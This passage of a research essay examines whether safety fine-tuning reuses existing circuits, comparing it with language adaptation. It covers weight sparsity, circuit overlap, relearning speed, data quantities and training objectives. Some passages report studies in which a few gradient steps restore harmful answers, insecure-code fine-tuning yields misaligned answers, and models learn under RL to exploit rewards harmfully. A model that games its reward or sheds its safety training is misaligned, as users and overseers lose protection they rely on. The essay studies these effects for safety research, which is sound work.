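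*Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its adaptation to mathematics, and found only 2.3% of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning starting from the mathematics model left 46.5% to 85.7% unchanged. The count of unchanged weights cannot show that domain adaptation involves almost no reuse, which would make premise 1 false, because it treats tiny and large changes alike. Elhady and colleagues avoided this problem in their Basque experiments by measuring how far the weights moved, but a total distance can hide a small change with a large effect.

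### What rounding hides

Much of the sparsity may come from how computers store the weights. Developers commonly use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that has only 128 values between one power of two and the next. These values are further apart for larger numbers, so a larger weight needs a larger update before its stored value changes. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, put the threshold at roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. In their reinforcement learning runs, about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% had the same bfloat16 value afterwards.

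Take a weight of about 0.01. The nearest values that bfloat16 can store are 0.009949, 0.010010 and 0.010071, about 0.000061 apart. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one step moves a weight by about 0.000003. A weight stored as 0.010010 becomes 0.010013, which rounds back to 0.010010. To round up to 0.010071 instead, it has to move half the gap, which takes 11 steps in the same direction. (The 1/256 rule, which is approximate, gives 13.)

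Whether the weight changes over those 11 steps depends on the training software. If the software keeps the weights only in bfloat16, every step starts again from 0.010010 and the weight never changes. Many developers keep a 32-bit master copy, in which small updates add up, and round it to bfloat16 whenever the model runs. The rounded weight then changes at the eleventh step. The 99% figure compares consecutive steps, so we can't use it to work out how much of the sparsity over a whole training run comes from rounding.

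There is other evidence that the share is large. Miahi and Belilovsky cite experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which training entirely in 32-bit precision removed the sparsity. They also point out that reinforcement learning usually needs lower learning rates than SFT to stay stable, so the difference between the two methods is partly due to learning rates. Precision affects DPO and SFT too. According to *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), updates made directly in bfloat16 need larger learning rates to make up for what rounding removes, whereas updates to a 32-bit master copy can change every weight. Two developers could therefore run the same safety training and get very different counts of changed weights.

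The share of weights counted as unchanged depends on the definition of "unchanged". Mukherjee and colleagues counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Path Not Taken* that a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counts as unchanged under that rule. They instead test whether the stored values are identical. For DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, they found 53.8% of weights unchanged, while Wu and colleagues, who used the 0.00001 rule, report 77.36% for the same model and starting point. Even under the stricter test, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT.

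Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes the sparsity look greater than it is, since most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. But they argue that rounding amplifies a real bias in where reinforcement learning changes the weights. They do not think rounding can be the whole explanation, because their training software accumulates gradients in 32-bit precision. They also compared five models that different teams had trained from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms. In one middle layer, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, depending on the matrix, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance.

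But rounding could account for part of that overlap, because small weights change most easily in bfloat16 and all five runs started with the same ones. Zhu and colleagues found that small weights did change more often than chance would predict. Their better evidence is that reinforcement learning barely rotated the directions that each weight matrix amplifies most, while SFT rotated them much more. DPO also barely rotated them in a model trained to follow instructions. This comparison does not depend on counting unchanged weights, though lower learning rates may also contribute to the difference. The bias is probably real, but these experiments do not show how much of the sparsity it explains.

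Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues limits what we can learn about circuits from any map of changed weights. They rotated the weights of two layers in a 4-billion-parameter model in a way that left its outputs exactly the same. They then trained this model and an unrotated copy, and compared which weights changed. The overlap fell to chance in the two rotated layers and stayed high in the others. Since both copies computed the same function before training, the location of a change depends partly on how the weights happen to encode a function, which makes it poor evidence about which function changed.

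Two updates can also change the same parts of a model in different ways. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of models trained separately from the same starting point and found that the two updates were almost at right angles in nearly every layer.

### Circuit overlap needs a baseline

Comparing circuits gets closer to the question of reuse. Researchers usually compare two circuits A and B with the Jaccard index, the number of components or connections in both divided by the number in either:

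J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical circuits score 1 and circuits with nothing in common score 0, but values in between are easy to misread. Two circuits of 100 heads that share 60 of them score 60/140, or 0.43, although most of each circuit is shared. The score expected by chance also rises with circuit size. Two random circuits that each contain a tenth of the model's components would score about 0.05, and two that each contain half would score about 0.33.

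Suppose the circuits extracted before and after safety fine-tuning have a Jaccard index of 0.5. Two circuits extracted from the same unchanged model might also score 0.5, so this score alone doesn't show that training replaced much of the circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) gives a way to measure how much extracted circuits vary without any training. Researchers draw several samples of test examples, extract a circuit from the same model with each, and average the Jaccard index over all pairs. The before-and-after score is evidence of change only if it falls clearly below this average.

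The baseline can be well below 1. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that EAP-IG, a common gradient-based method for estimating each connection's effect, finds significantly different circuits when the examples are resampled from the same distribution. The paper proposes a replacement that is usually more stable. Changing the method can also have a large effect. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), agreement between circuits that different methods extracted for the same task ranged from 0.28 to 0.60 and was lower in larger models.

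Extracted circuits are still more stable than random ones. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analytic choices for one task in one model, and its measure of instability was 0.27 for the extracted circuits and 0.42 for random circuits of the same size.

A stable circuit may also contain little that is specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested this on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each task, it extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples and kept the parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits. It did this once with whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks as the parts, and once with individual neurons from the feed-forward blocks.

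It then asked two questions. The first was how much of a typical example's circuit belonged to the shared task circuit, a measure of consistency. The second was whether disabling a task's own circuit did more damage to that task than disabling another task's circuit, a measure of specificity. With EAP-IG, the results were:

| Parts of the circuit | Share of an example's circuit found in the task circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost when disabling the task's own circuit |
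|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and feed-forward blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits made of whole components were consistent but had almost no specificity, partly because different tasks shared so many components. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in all six task circuits, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few of their neurons recurred from one example to the next.

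The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. At the component level, circuits found by two methods on the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits found by EAP-IG on two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A study that used one method before training and another afterwards could therefore find a large change even if training had not altered the model.

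The choice of parts can also bias the result. Comparing whole components before and after training is likely to show high overlap, because even unrelated tasks share most of their components. Comparing neurons is likely to show low overlap, because circuits differ so much between examples of one task. The turnover that Mousavi and colleagues found while training on Wikipedia articles should be compared with such baselines. New computation can also arise despite high overlap, as in the second phase of the experiments by Ou and colleagues, when the circuit's layout had settled but recall kept improving.

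### What fast relearning shows

Relearning tests go back to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in the 1880s described how people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. Psychologists call this effect savings. Its size depends on what the researcher compares relearning with. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) notes that earlier work has used the learner's own first attempt, different material, or a model that never had the knowledge. For a language model, its own first attempt is a weak comparison, because anything useful the model learned between the two attempts could also speed up the second.

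In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) ran a well-controlled version with 109-million-parameter speech recognition models, to imitate children who are adopted abroad and forget their first language. They trained the models on German speech for 8,400 updates, then switched abruptly to French. Within 4,000 updates, accuracy on German had fallen to 25.9%, about what a model scored on scrambled audio. By the end of the French training, the models were as good at French as models trained only on French (93.6% and 93.7%).

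The researchers then trained the models on German again and counted the steps to 70% accuracy. Models that had previously learned German needed 14.3% fewer steps than French-only models and 12.8% fewer than models that had switched from English to French. The English-to-French models had also learned an earlier language and then switched, so most of the advantage came from the earlier German.

To locate the advantage, Plantinga and colleagues swapped blocks of layers between the German-to-French and French-only models. They briefly trained the altered models on French so the layers would work together, then retrained them on German. Swapping the earliest layers, which process sound before the model forms distinct speech sounds, reduced the gap in relearning speed the most. In other tests, traces of German also appeared mainly in these layers.

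So some traces of the German training survived, but the test does not show whether the models used them for French. The traces were not necessary for good French, because the French-only models reached the same accuracy without them. The German-to-French models might still have used the traces in their early layers when learning French. To find out, researchers would have to remove the traces and measure the effect on French.

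The same gap appears in safety research. Qi and colleagues restored harmful answers in Llama-2-7B-Chat within a few gradient steps, which suggests that the ability to give them survived safety training. But this result doesn't show whether the model refuses with circuits it already had. Safety training could have built an entirely new refusal mechanism while leaving the old ability intact. Once further training disabled that mechanism, harmful answers would return just as quickly as if safety training had only rerouted existing circuits.

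A proper control is also harder to obtain for safety. Plantinga and colleagues could train small speech models from scratch on French alone. For a safety-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, the equivalent is a model that has never been able to give harmful answers. Base models usually can, so researchers would have to pretrain one on data without the relevant knowledge. An easier but weaker comparison is to teach the safety-tuned model an unrelated behaviour of similar difficulty and check whether the harmful behaviour returns faster than the model learns the unrelated one.

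### Making a language adaptation and a safety fine-tune comparable

A fair comparison would start both kinds of training from the same base model, so that differences between models could not explain the result. One copy of Llama 2 7B would learn Basque on billions of tokens, and another would get safety fine-tuning on 20,000 examples. Researchers would need at least these measurements on both:

| Measurement | What to record | What to compare it with |
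|---|---|---|
| Weight change | Distance moved in each layer, from 32-bit copies of the weights | The same base model trained for as many steps on ordinary text or ordinary instructions |
| Circuit overlap | The circuit for the new behaviour after training, and for the closest old behaviour before it, using the same method and circuit size | Repeated extractions from each model, and circuits for unrelated tasks |
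| Restored components | How well the new behaviour survives when the circuit's components get their original weights back | Restoring the same number of randomly chosen components of the same types |
| Relearning speed | Steps needed to recover a behaviour that training suppressed | A model that never had the behaviour, retrained with the same settings |

The study has to start from the "closest old behaviour" because the base model may have no circuit for the new one. Llama 2 7B scored close to chance on Basque questions, so a study of Basque verb agreement would have to start from the model's circuit for English verb agreement. For refusal, a reasonable starting point is the circuit that continues "I cannot" into a polite refusal.

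The most direct test of rerouting is to restore the components in the model's refusal circuit to their base-model weights while keeping the rest of the update. If the model still refuses harmful requests, those components can support refusal with the weights they had before safety training, as rerouting requires. If refusals disappear, and restoring random components reduces them much less, then safety training had to change the components themselves. The Basque model could pass this test while the safety-tuned model fails it, and language adaptation would then be a poor guide to safety fine-tuning.

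## Comparing the amount of training data

The inference assumes that safety fine-tuning uses far less data than language adaptation (premise 2) and that less data means less change (premise 3). Premise 2 is true of the two recurring cases, although the size of the gap depends on what we count. Premise 3 is much weaker, and some of the best evidence against it comes from Llama 2 7B, the model that researchers adapted to Basque.

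### The gap in the two cases

Each of the 10,000 steps in the Basque run covered up to 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens, for a total of about 10.5 billion:

10,000 × 256 × 4,096 = 10,485,760,000

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, a safety study, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. Their main dataset has 16,000 prompts from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, and 4,000 from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. If we assume that each prompt and its response total 200 tokens, the dataset has 4 million tokens, of which 0.8 million concern safety. On that assumption, the Basque run was about 2,600 times as large as the whole dataset and 13,000 times as large as its safety part.

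These ratios are rough. Examples in the two instruction datasets discussed below average about 260 and 660 tokens, and using 660 lowers the first ratio to about 800. The Basque total also includes about two passes through the corpus, while the 4 million tokens cover only one of the three passes Nguyen and colleagues made through their examples. Counting every pass on both sides gives ratios of about 870 and 4,400. The gap is large in every case, so premise 2 holds here.

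### What more tokens did to Llama 2 7B

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) comes closest to a controlled comparison. Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on programming and mathematics, using both continued pretraining and instruction tuning for each subject. For continued pretraining, they used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or of web pages about mathematics. For instruction tuning, they used 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, or 103 million tokens of mathematical ones, and repeated them up to 16 times.

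Forgetting is measured by the model's average score on three tests of common sense and school science, which have little to do with the new subjects. A lower score means more forgetting. The table shows results from training all the weights. The models that changed least, which used low-rank LoRA, scored about 0.65.

| Training | Shortest run | Score | Longest run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 250 million tokens | 0.625 | 20 billion tokens | 0.545 |
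| Code, instruction tuning | 73 million (1 pass) | 0.595 | 1.16 billion (16 passes) | 0.414 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 250 million tokens | 0.634 | 20 billion tokens | 0.618 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 103 million (1 pass) | 0.598 | 1.6 billion (16 passes) | 0.559 |

Within each kind of training, the longest run caused more forgetting than the shortest, as premise 3 predicts, but the prediction fails between the two kinds. Instruction tuning on code lowered the score to 0.414 after 16 passes over 73 million tokens, while continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens lowered it only to 0.545. Even a single pass of instruction tuning left the score at 0.595, about the same as continued pretraining on 4 billion tokens (0.599), which is 55 times as much text.

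Part of the difference on code may come from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. When Biderman and colleagues searched for good settings, full instruction tuning on code worked best at 0.00005, five times the rate they used for continued pretraining. But both kinds of training on mathematics used a rate of 0.00001, and one pass through the mathematical instructions still caused more forgetting than 20 billion tokens of web pages.

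Instruction tuning does not always have this effect. Biderman and colleagues also trained the model on Tülu-v2-mix, about 326,000 examples of conversation, science, code and other material. The score was 0.660 after two passes, with no sign of forgetting, and 0.621 after six. The narrow datasets caused more forgetting than this broad one. The safety dataset in our recurring case is four-fifths general instructions, so it may be more like the broad one.

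The best support for premise 3 in this study is the rank of the updates. Biderman and colleagues broke each update from the code run into independent directions and counted how many were needed to explain 90% of its variance. After 250 million tokens, the earliest point they measured, the count was already 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA update. It rose as training continued and was higher in the feed-forward layers than in the attention layers.

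We can't extend this result to instruction tuning, because Biderman and colleagues measured rank only for continued pretraining. They say that updates from instruction tuning might have lower rank. They also found that adding a little random noise to a weight matrix produces a similar spread of directions, so a high-rank update doesn't prove that the model has built anything new.

Forgetting is also a change in behaviour, so these experiments show that a smaller dataset can disturb a model more than a larger one, but they don't show what happened to the model's components.

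### Why token count is a poor measure of change

The number of tokens doesn't measure how far training moves the weights. Adam, a widely used method of updating weights, moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, however many tokens the step covers. How far a weight can move therefore depends on the number of steps and the learning rate.

The Basque run took 10,000 steps at a learning rate of up to 0.0001. Nguyen and colleagues processed 128 examples per step, so three passes through 20,000 examples took about 470 steps, at a learning rate of up to 0.00001. If both used this kind of optimiser, weights in the Basque run could move about 200 times as far, a much smaller difference than the gap in tokens suggests. This is only an upper limit, because Elhady and colleagues found very different weight changes in two Basque runs with the same number of steps and the same learning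 rate.

The training method can also matter when the data stays the same. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that training all of a model's weights on safety examples alone severely damaged the model's general abilities, while LoRA training on harmful requests with safe responses improved safety substantially with little damage to those abilities.

Repeating the same text adds training but no new information. In the code experiment, 15 more passes lowered the score from 0.595 to 0.414. A short run can also overtrain a model. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), 40 steps of fine-tuning on insecure code were enough to make some models give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The effect was consistent only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, and stopping before the model had fully learned the coding task often prevented it.

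Forgetting also depends, as with Basque, on how badly the model predicts the new text at first. This may be why the mathematical web pages caused the least forgetting in the study by Biderman and colleagues. They consist largely of ordinary English sentences, which Llama 2 predicts well. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the same idea to individual examples and finds that those with large gradients are the most likely to make a safety-tuned model revert to its earlier behaviour.

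Examples also differ in how much they tell the model about the behaviour in question. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show this with an experiment in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model continues to learn from documents. Their models had to choose a crew for a trading voyage, either by following a charter of fair rules or by maximising profit.

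They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13%.

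The paper gives the size of those 164 examples as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another. Either way, the mid-training used thousands of times as many tokens, a ratio similar to that between the Basque run and the safety fine-tuning. The small dataset had more influence because the other examples gave no information about which motive to follow.

This is strong evidence against premise 3 if "change" means a change in behaviour, but it is less clear evidence about the model's internals. In ordinary conversation, the profit-seeking model's answers still reflected knowledge of the charter's rules and endorsed them about as often as the other model's did. The fine-tuning reversed the model's choices without erasing what it had learned from the larger dataset, which is compatible with rerouting.

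The value of an additional example also changes during safety training. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on growing numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and the share of responses that were not unsafe rose from 62.9% to 98.1%. A few hundred examples were enough to change what the model refused, but beyond 150 to 200 of each kind, it began refusing many more harmless requests.

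### The elasticity theory

A defender of the inference could accept all this and argue that pretraining ultimately has more influence than fine-tuning because it uses far more data. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a theory, using the term "elasticity" for a fine-tuned model's tendency to return to its pretraining behaviour.

The theory treats a language model as a program for compressing its training data. A model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits, so compression measures how well the model fits each dataset. A model has limited capacity, and the theory assumes that each dataset influences the model in proportion to its size.

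Suppose a model has learned from a large pretraining set D₁ and a small alignment set D₂, and then receives a little further training on a third set, D₃. Ji and colleagues derive how quickly its fit to the first two gets worse:

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), with k = |D₁| / |D₂| and l = |D₃| / |D₂|

Here γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses D₁ and D₂, and Θ means the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times as large as the alignment set, the fit to the alignment data gets worse about 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data changes. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force acts on both and the weaker one stretches more.

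They tested the theory in two ways. First, they fine-tuned base models and saved three checkpoints along the way. They trained later checkpoints on the responses of earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on the responses of later ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier responses gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets, but the difference ranged from a negligible 0.0002 to nearly 0.1. Training loss also depends on how predictable the responses are, so a lower loss need not mean that the model is being pulled back toward its earlier behavior.

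In the second test, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

The second result is hard to reconcile with the formula. A larger alignment set should act as a stiffer spring, so a model trained on 10,000 safe examples should lose less than one trained on 1,000. Ji and colleagues attribute the 10,000-example model's faster drop to its greater distance from its pretraining behaviour. That is plausible, but it means that dataset size alone does not determine the outcome.

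The theory also treats the datasets as if the model learned them together, so it leaves out the order of training, the learning rate and the number of passes. Yet order mattered in the Basque experiments, where the model needed English text only at the start, but without it lost much of an old skill despite its far larger pretraining set. Ji and colleagues say the theory's main limitation is a different assumption, about the statistical distribution of the data. They also did not test elasticity over the whole of pretraining and alignment.

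Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different explanation. They derive how the probability of a safe response changes during SFT and split the change into a push from the new data and a "rebound" that depends on the model's current predictions. In the simplest version of their equations, the rebound at one position in the response is:

rebound = −p⁺ · Σᵢ (qᵢ⁺)² + p⁻ · Σᵢ (qᵢ⁻)²

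Here p⁺ is the probability that the response will turn out safe, and p⁻ is the probability that it won't. The probability that the next token is i is qᵢ⁺ if the response turns out safe and qᵢ⁻ if it doesn't. A negative rebound pulls the model away from safety.

If a model is safe 95% of the time and all its safe responses start with the same token, the first term is −0.95. If those responses are spread evenly over ten opening tokens, the first term is only −0.095. The result depends on how uniform the model's responses are, and the size of the pretraining set does not appear in the equation.

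Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on four safety datasets, ranging from refusals that follow a fixed template to refusals in many styles. The more uniform the safety data, the faster the models lost their safety in later training, even on ordinary instructions. In another experiment, models that had learned to behave badly also reverted within a few steps of training on benign data.

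They also found an effect of earlier training that elasticity does not explain. They trained models to be safe, reversed that training until the safety score was back near its starting point, then repeated the safety training. Models with a longer first round of safety training relearned faster, although all started the final round with about the same score. If only the pull of pretraining mattered, models with equal scores should relearn equally fast. The results fit the equations, but the experiments do not measure the two forces directly, and the theory covers only SFT on limited data.

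Both theories are about a model's outputs, so, like relearning tests, they leave open whether the model refused with old circuits or new ones.

### How much safety training models now receive

Compared with published recipes, 20,000 examples is at the low end. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) gives counts for the post-training data of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The SFT stage uses the Tülu 3 mixture, with 866,138 examples of all kinds, and the DPO stage uses 378,301 preference pairs. None of the preference data is labelled as safety data, but 14,534 of the pairs reuse safety prompts from the SFT stage word for word.

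For Ai2's next generation, *Olmo 3* (2025), the safety data is easier to count. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the list of datasets, which includes three safety sets with 110,295 SFT examples and 26,671 preference pairs. These are about 5% of the 2.1 million SFT examples and 18% of the 150,000 pairs. At 200 tokens each, the SFT safety examples total about 22 million tokens. That is 28 times the safety data in our recurring case, but the Basque run was still almost 500 times as large.

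More safety training did not make Olmo 3 steadily safer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version after each training stage. On one benchmark, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, and SFT for the Instruct version reduced this to 3.0%. The rate rose after DPO and was 3.9% in the final model. The stages differ in their data and objectives, so we can't attribute the rise to any one cause.

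How much data a model needs also depends on its size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's 8-billion-parameter models needed a higher proportion of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter models to become about as safe.

The largest increases come from work that moves safety training to an earlier stage. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) started from 185,000 safety and general prompts and had the base model write documents and reasoning about them. It then trained the model on about 200 million tokens of this text, with the same next-token objective as pretraining. That is 50 times as many tokens as in our safety case, and about a fiftieth of the Basque run.

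In Qwen3-8B, mid-training reduced the average success rate of harmful requests from 25.4% to 4.9% before any SFT. Most of the safety gain also survived later fine-tuning on general data alone. Zhao and colleagues changed the content of the data and the stage at which the model saw it as well as the quantity, so we can't tell from this experiment whether more safety data by itself makes safety more durable.

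Other results on mid-training are less encouraging. Baines and colleagues used up to 1 billion tokens, a tenth of the Basque run, and small amounts of conflicting fine-tuning data still weakened the effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AI made a model less aligned in similar settings, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason.

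Documents that a model trains on before fine-tuning can also change what it learns from fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that explained the same cheese preferences, one set by appeal to affordability and the other by appeal to pro-American values. After identical fine-tuning on the cheese preferences, each model generalised to the value in its own documents, so the number of fine-tuning examples can't explain the difference.

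Some developers address safety during pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes filtering out harmful text as the most common method and cites the Llama and Qwen teams as examples. Its own method splits the pretraining text into segments of a few hundred tokens and adds a short safety reflection to each. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) trained copies of one model on different data in the last part of pretraining, then applied the same SFT and DPO to each. Including safety data in the last part of pretraining changed the results of SFT and DPO.

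"Small" therefore still fairly describes the fine-tuning by Nguyen and colleagues. It also fairly describes the safety data in Olmo 3's post-training when compared with the Basque run. It no longer fits the mid-training that Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models, or the training by Baines and colleagues, which used hundreds of millions of tokens. Public evidence doesn't establish whether it fits the leading commercial models, and Baines and colleagues warn that their own methods may not match what the companies behind those models do.

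The label is also doubtful for one of the models in our recurring case. Huang and colleagues excluded the base version of Qwen3-8B from their safety tests because its developers had already built safety alignment into it. Nguyen and colleagues' measurements fit this. Before any fine-tuning, harmful requests from one benchmark succeeded 33.3% of the time with Qwen3, compared with 65.5% for Llama 3.1 and 72.1% for Gemma 2. The 4,000 safety examples were added to earlier safety training of unknown size.

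## Comparing the training objectives

An objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers, such as the probability of the next token or a score for a whole response. It determines which changes to a model count as improvements, so two runs on the same amount of text can have very different effects. Language adaptation and safety fine-tuning have different objectives, and the objectives of common safety fine-tuning methods also differ.

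### What each objective protects

Next-token training lowers the average of

−log π(x_t | x_<t)

where x_t is the token at position t, x_<t is the text before it, and π is the probability the model assigns. Predicting broad text takes grammar, facts, arithmetic and much else. If a model loses one of these abilities, its predictions get worse somewhere in the data and the loss rises, so training tends to preserve whatever the text uses. It doesn't protect anything else, as the loss of in-context learning in the Basque-only run illustrates.

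SFT uses the same next-token loss as pretraining but usually computes it only on the response tokens. If every response in the dataset is a refusal, a model can forget algebra without any rise in the loss. Developers can guard against this by mixing in general examples or by penalising the model for moving away from its starting point.

An experiment in *SAVeR²* measured what general data contributes when the safety training is reinforcement learning. With general reasoning problems in the mix, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 93.06% on MATH-500, a mathematics test, and 33.73% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Without them it scored 90.60% and 30.13%, and it was no safer overall. The full method also edits the safety gradient g_s whenever it conflicts with the reasoning gradient g_r:

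g̃_s = g_s − min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖² · g_r

When the safety and reasoning gradients conflict, the formula removes the part of the safety update that would make reasoning worse. Otherwise, it leaves the update unchanged. The protection was incomplete, because the model scored lower on LiveCodeBench than the 39.76% it had scored before any safety training.

Preference optimisation adds something that next-token training lacks, a response to avoid. DPO minimises

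−log σ( β · [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] )

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reference model π₀ is usually the model before this stage, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to it. ORPO has no reference model and combines SFT on the preferred response with a penalty that depends on the odds of the rejected one. Training on Basque makes other text less likely only because probabilities must add up to one.

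### The optimum under a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the model close to its starting point. For a fixed prompt, training then maximises

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log[ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

where r(y) is the reward for response y. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best possible π. The probabilities must sum to 1, so we add a multiplier λ for that constraint, differentiate with respect to π(y), and set the result to zero:

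r(y) − β ( log[ π(y) / π₀(y) ] + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and Z rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Two responses with equal rewards keep their old ratio. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats this as a generalised form of Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior. The result is older than language models. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists published it in the 2000s and language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

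If every refusal earns the same reward and every other response earns 4β less, the odds of refusing increase by a factor of exp(4), or about 54.6.

- **A common behaviour.** A base model that refuses 35% of harmful requests has odds of 0.35/0.65, or 0.54. The new odds are 29.4, which is a refusal rate of about 97%.
- **A rare behaviour.** A behaviour that appears once in a million responses has odds of 0.000001. The new odds are 0.0000546, so it still appears only about 0.005% of the time. Raising it to 97% would take a reward gap of about 17β.

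The same training signal can therefore make one behaviour nearly universal and leave another rarely seen. The 35% is realistic, since about a third of the harmful requests in one benchmark failed with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Some of those failures were probably poor answers rather than refusals.

A lower β makes rare behaviours easier to reach, because the same reward gap is then a larger multiple of β. But as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a response with zero probability in the starting model stays at zero however small β becomes. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so sampling is the more practical obstacle. Training can reward a behaviour only if it appears in the samples, and a behaviour that the model produces once in a million responses has only a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 samples.

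*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) gives an example of this dependence on the starting model. In one training environment, two base models of about 7 billion parameters learned to exploit the reward in harmful ways. Safety-trained chat models of the same size showed little or none of this behaviour under the same reinforcement learning. The paper attributes the difference to how rarely the chat models generated harmful behaviour in the first place. SFT doesn't have this limitation because developers write the response, and a response to which the model assigns very low probability produces a large loss.

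The derivation also applies to one prompt at a time, so a KL penalty computed on harmful requests does not directly constrain how the model answers a question about algebra. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that the target distribution depends jointly on the reward, the reference model, and both the type and strength of the penalty.

### Why reweighting does not establish reuse

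In the formula for KL-penalised training, every response was already available, and training only changes how often each one appears. This resembles rerouting, but the formula describes only outputs, so we can't infer from it whether training rerouted the model's circuits.

Almost any trained model fits the formula. For any two models that give every response some probability, we can define a reward

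r(y) = β · log[ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

and the second model becomes a reweighted version of the first. This works for the Basque model and its base. It would also work if training had replaced every circuit in the network, so fitting the formula can't be evidence that circuits survived.

The network also has to compute the reweighting. A safety reward depends on both the request and the response, because refusing is right for some requests and wrong for others. To apply the factor exp(r/β), the model must distinguish the two kinds of request. If the base model already distinguishes them, training can connect that distinction to its existing way of refusing. Otherwise, training has to build a new detector, even though the outputs would still look like a reweighting of the base model's outputs.

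Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, 2026) tested whether a model whose outputs stay close to those of its starting point also keeps similar circuits. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then continued training it with reinforcement learning. To find the attention heads that mattered to each version's answers, they replaced heads' activations with those from an altered question, such as one about a different molecule, and looked for a small set of replacements that produced the altered question's answer.

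The original model's circuit had 297 heads, about half of all the heads in the model. The SFT model's circuit included 52% of those 297 heads, compared with about 68% after reinforcement learning. In the runs that scored highest on the new task, this share fell from 63.5% to 59.0% between the first and second pass of SFT, but rose from 69.8% to 72.5% in reinforcement learning.

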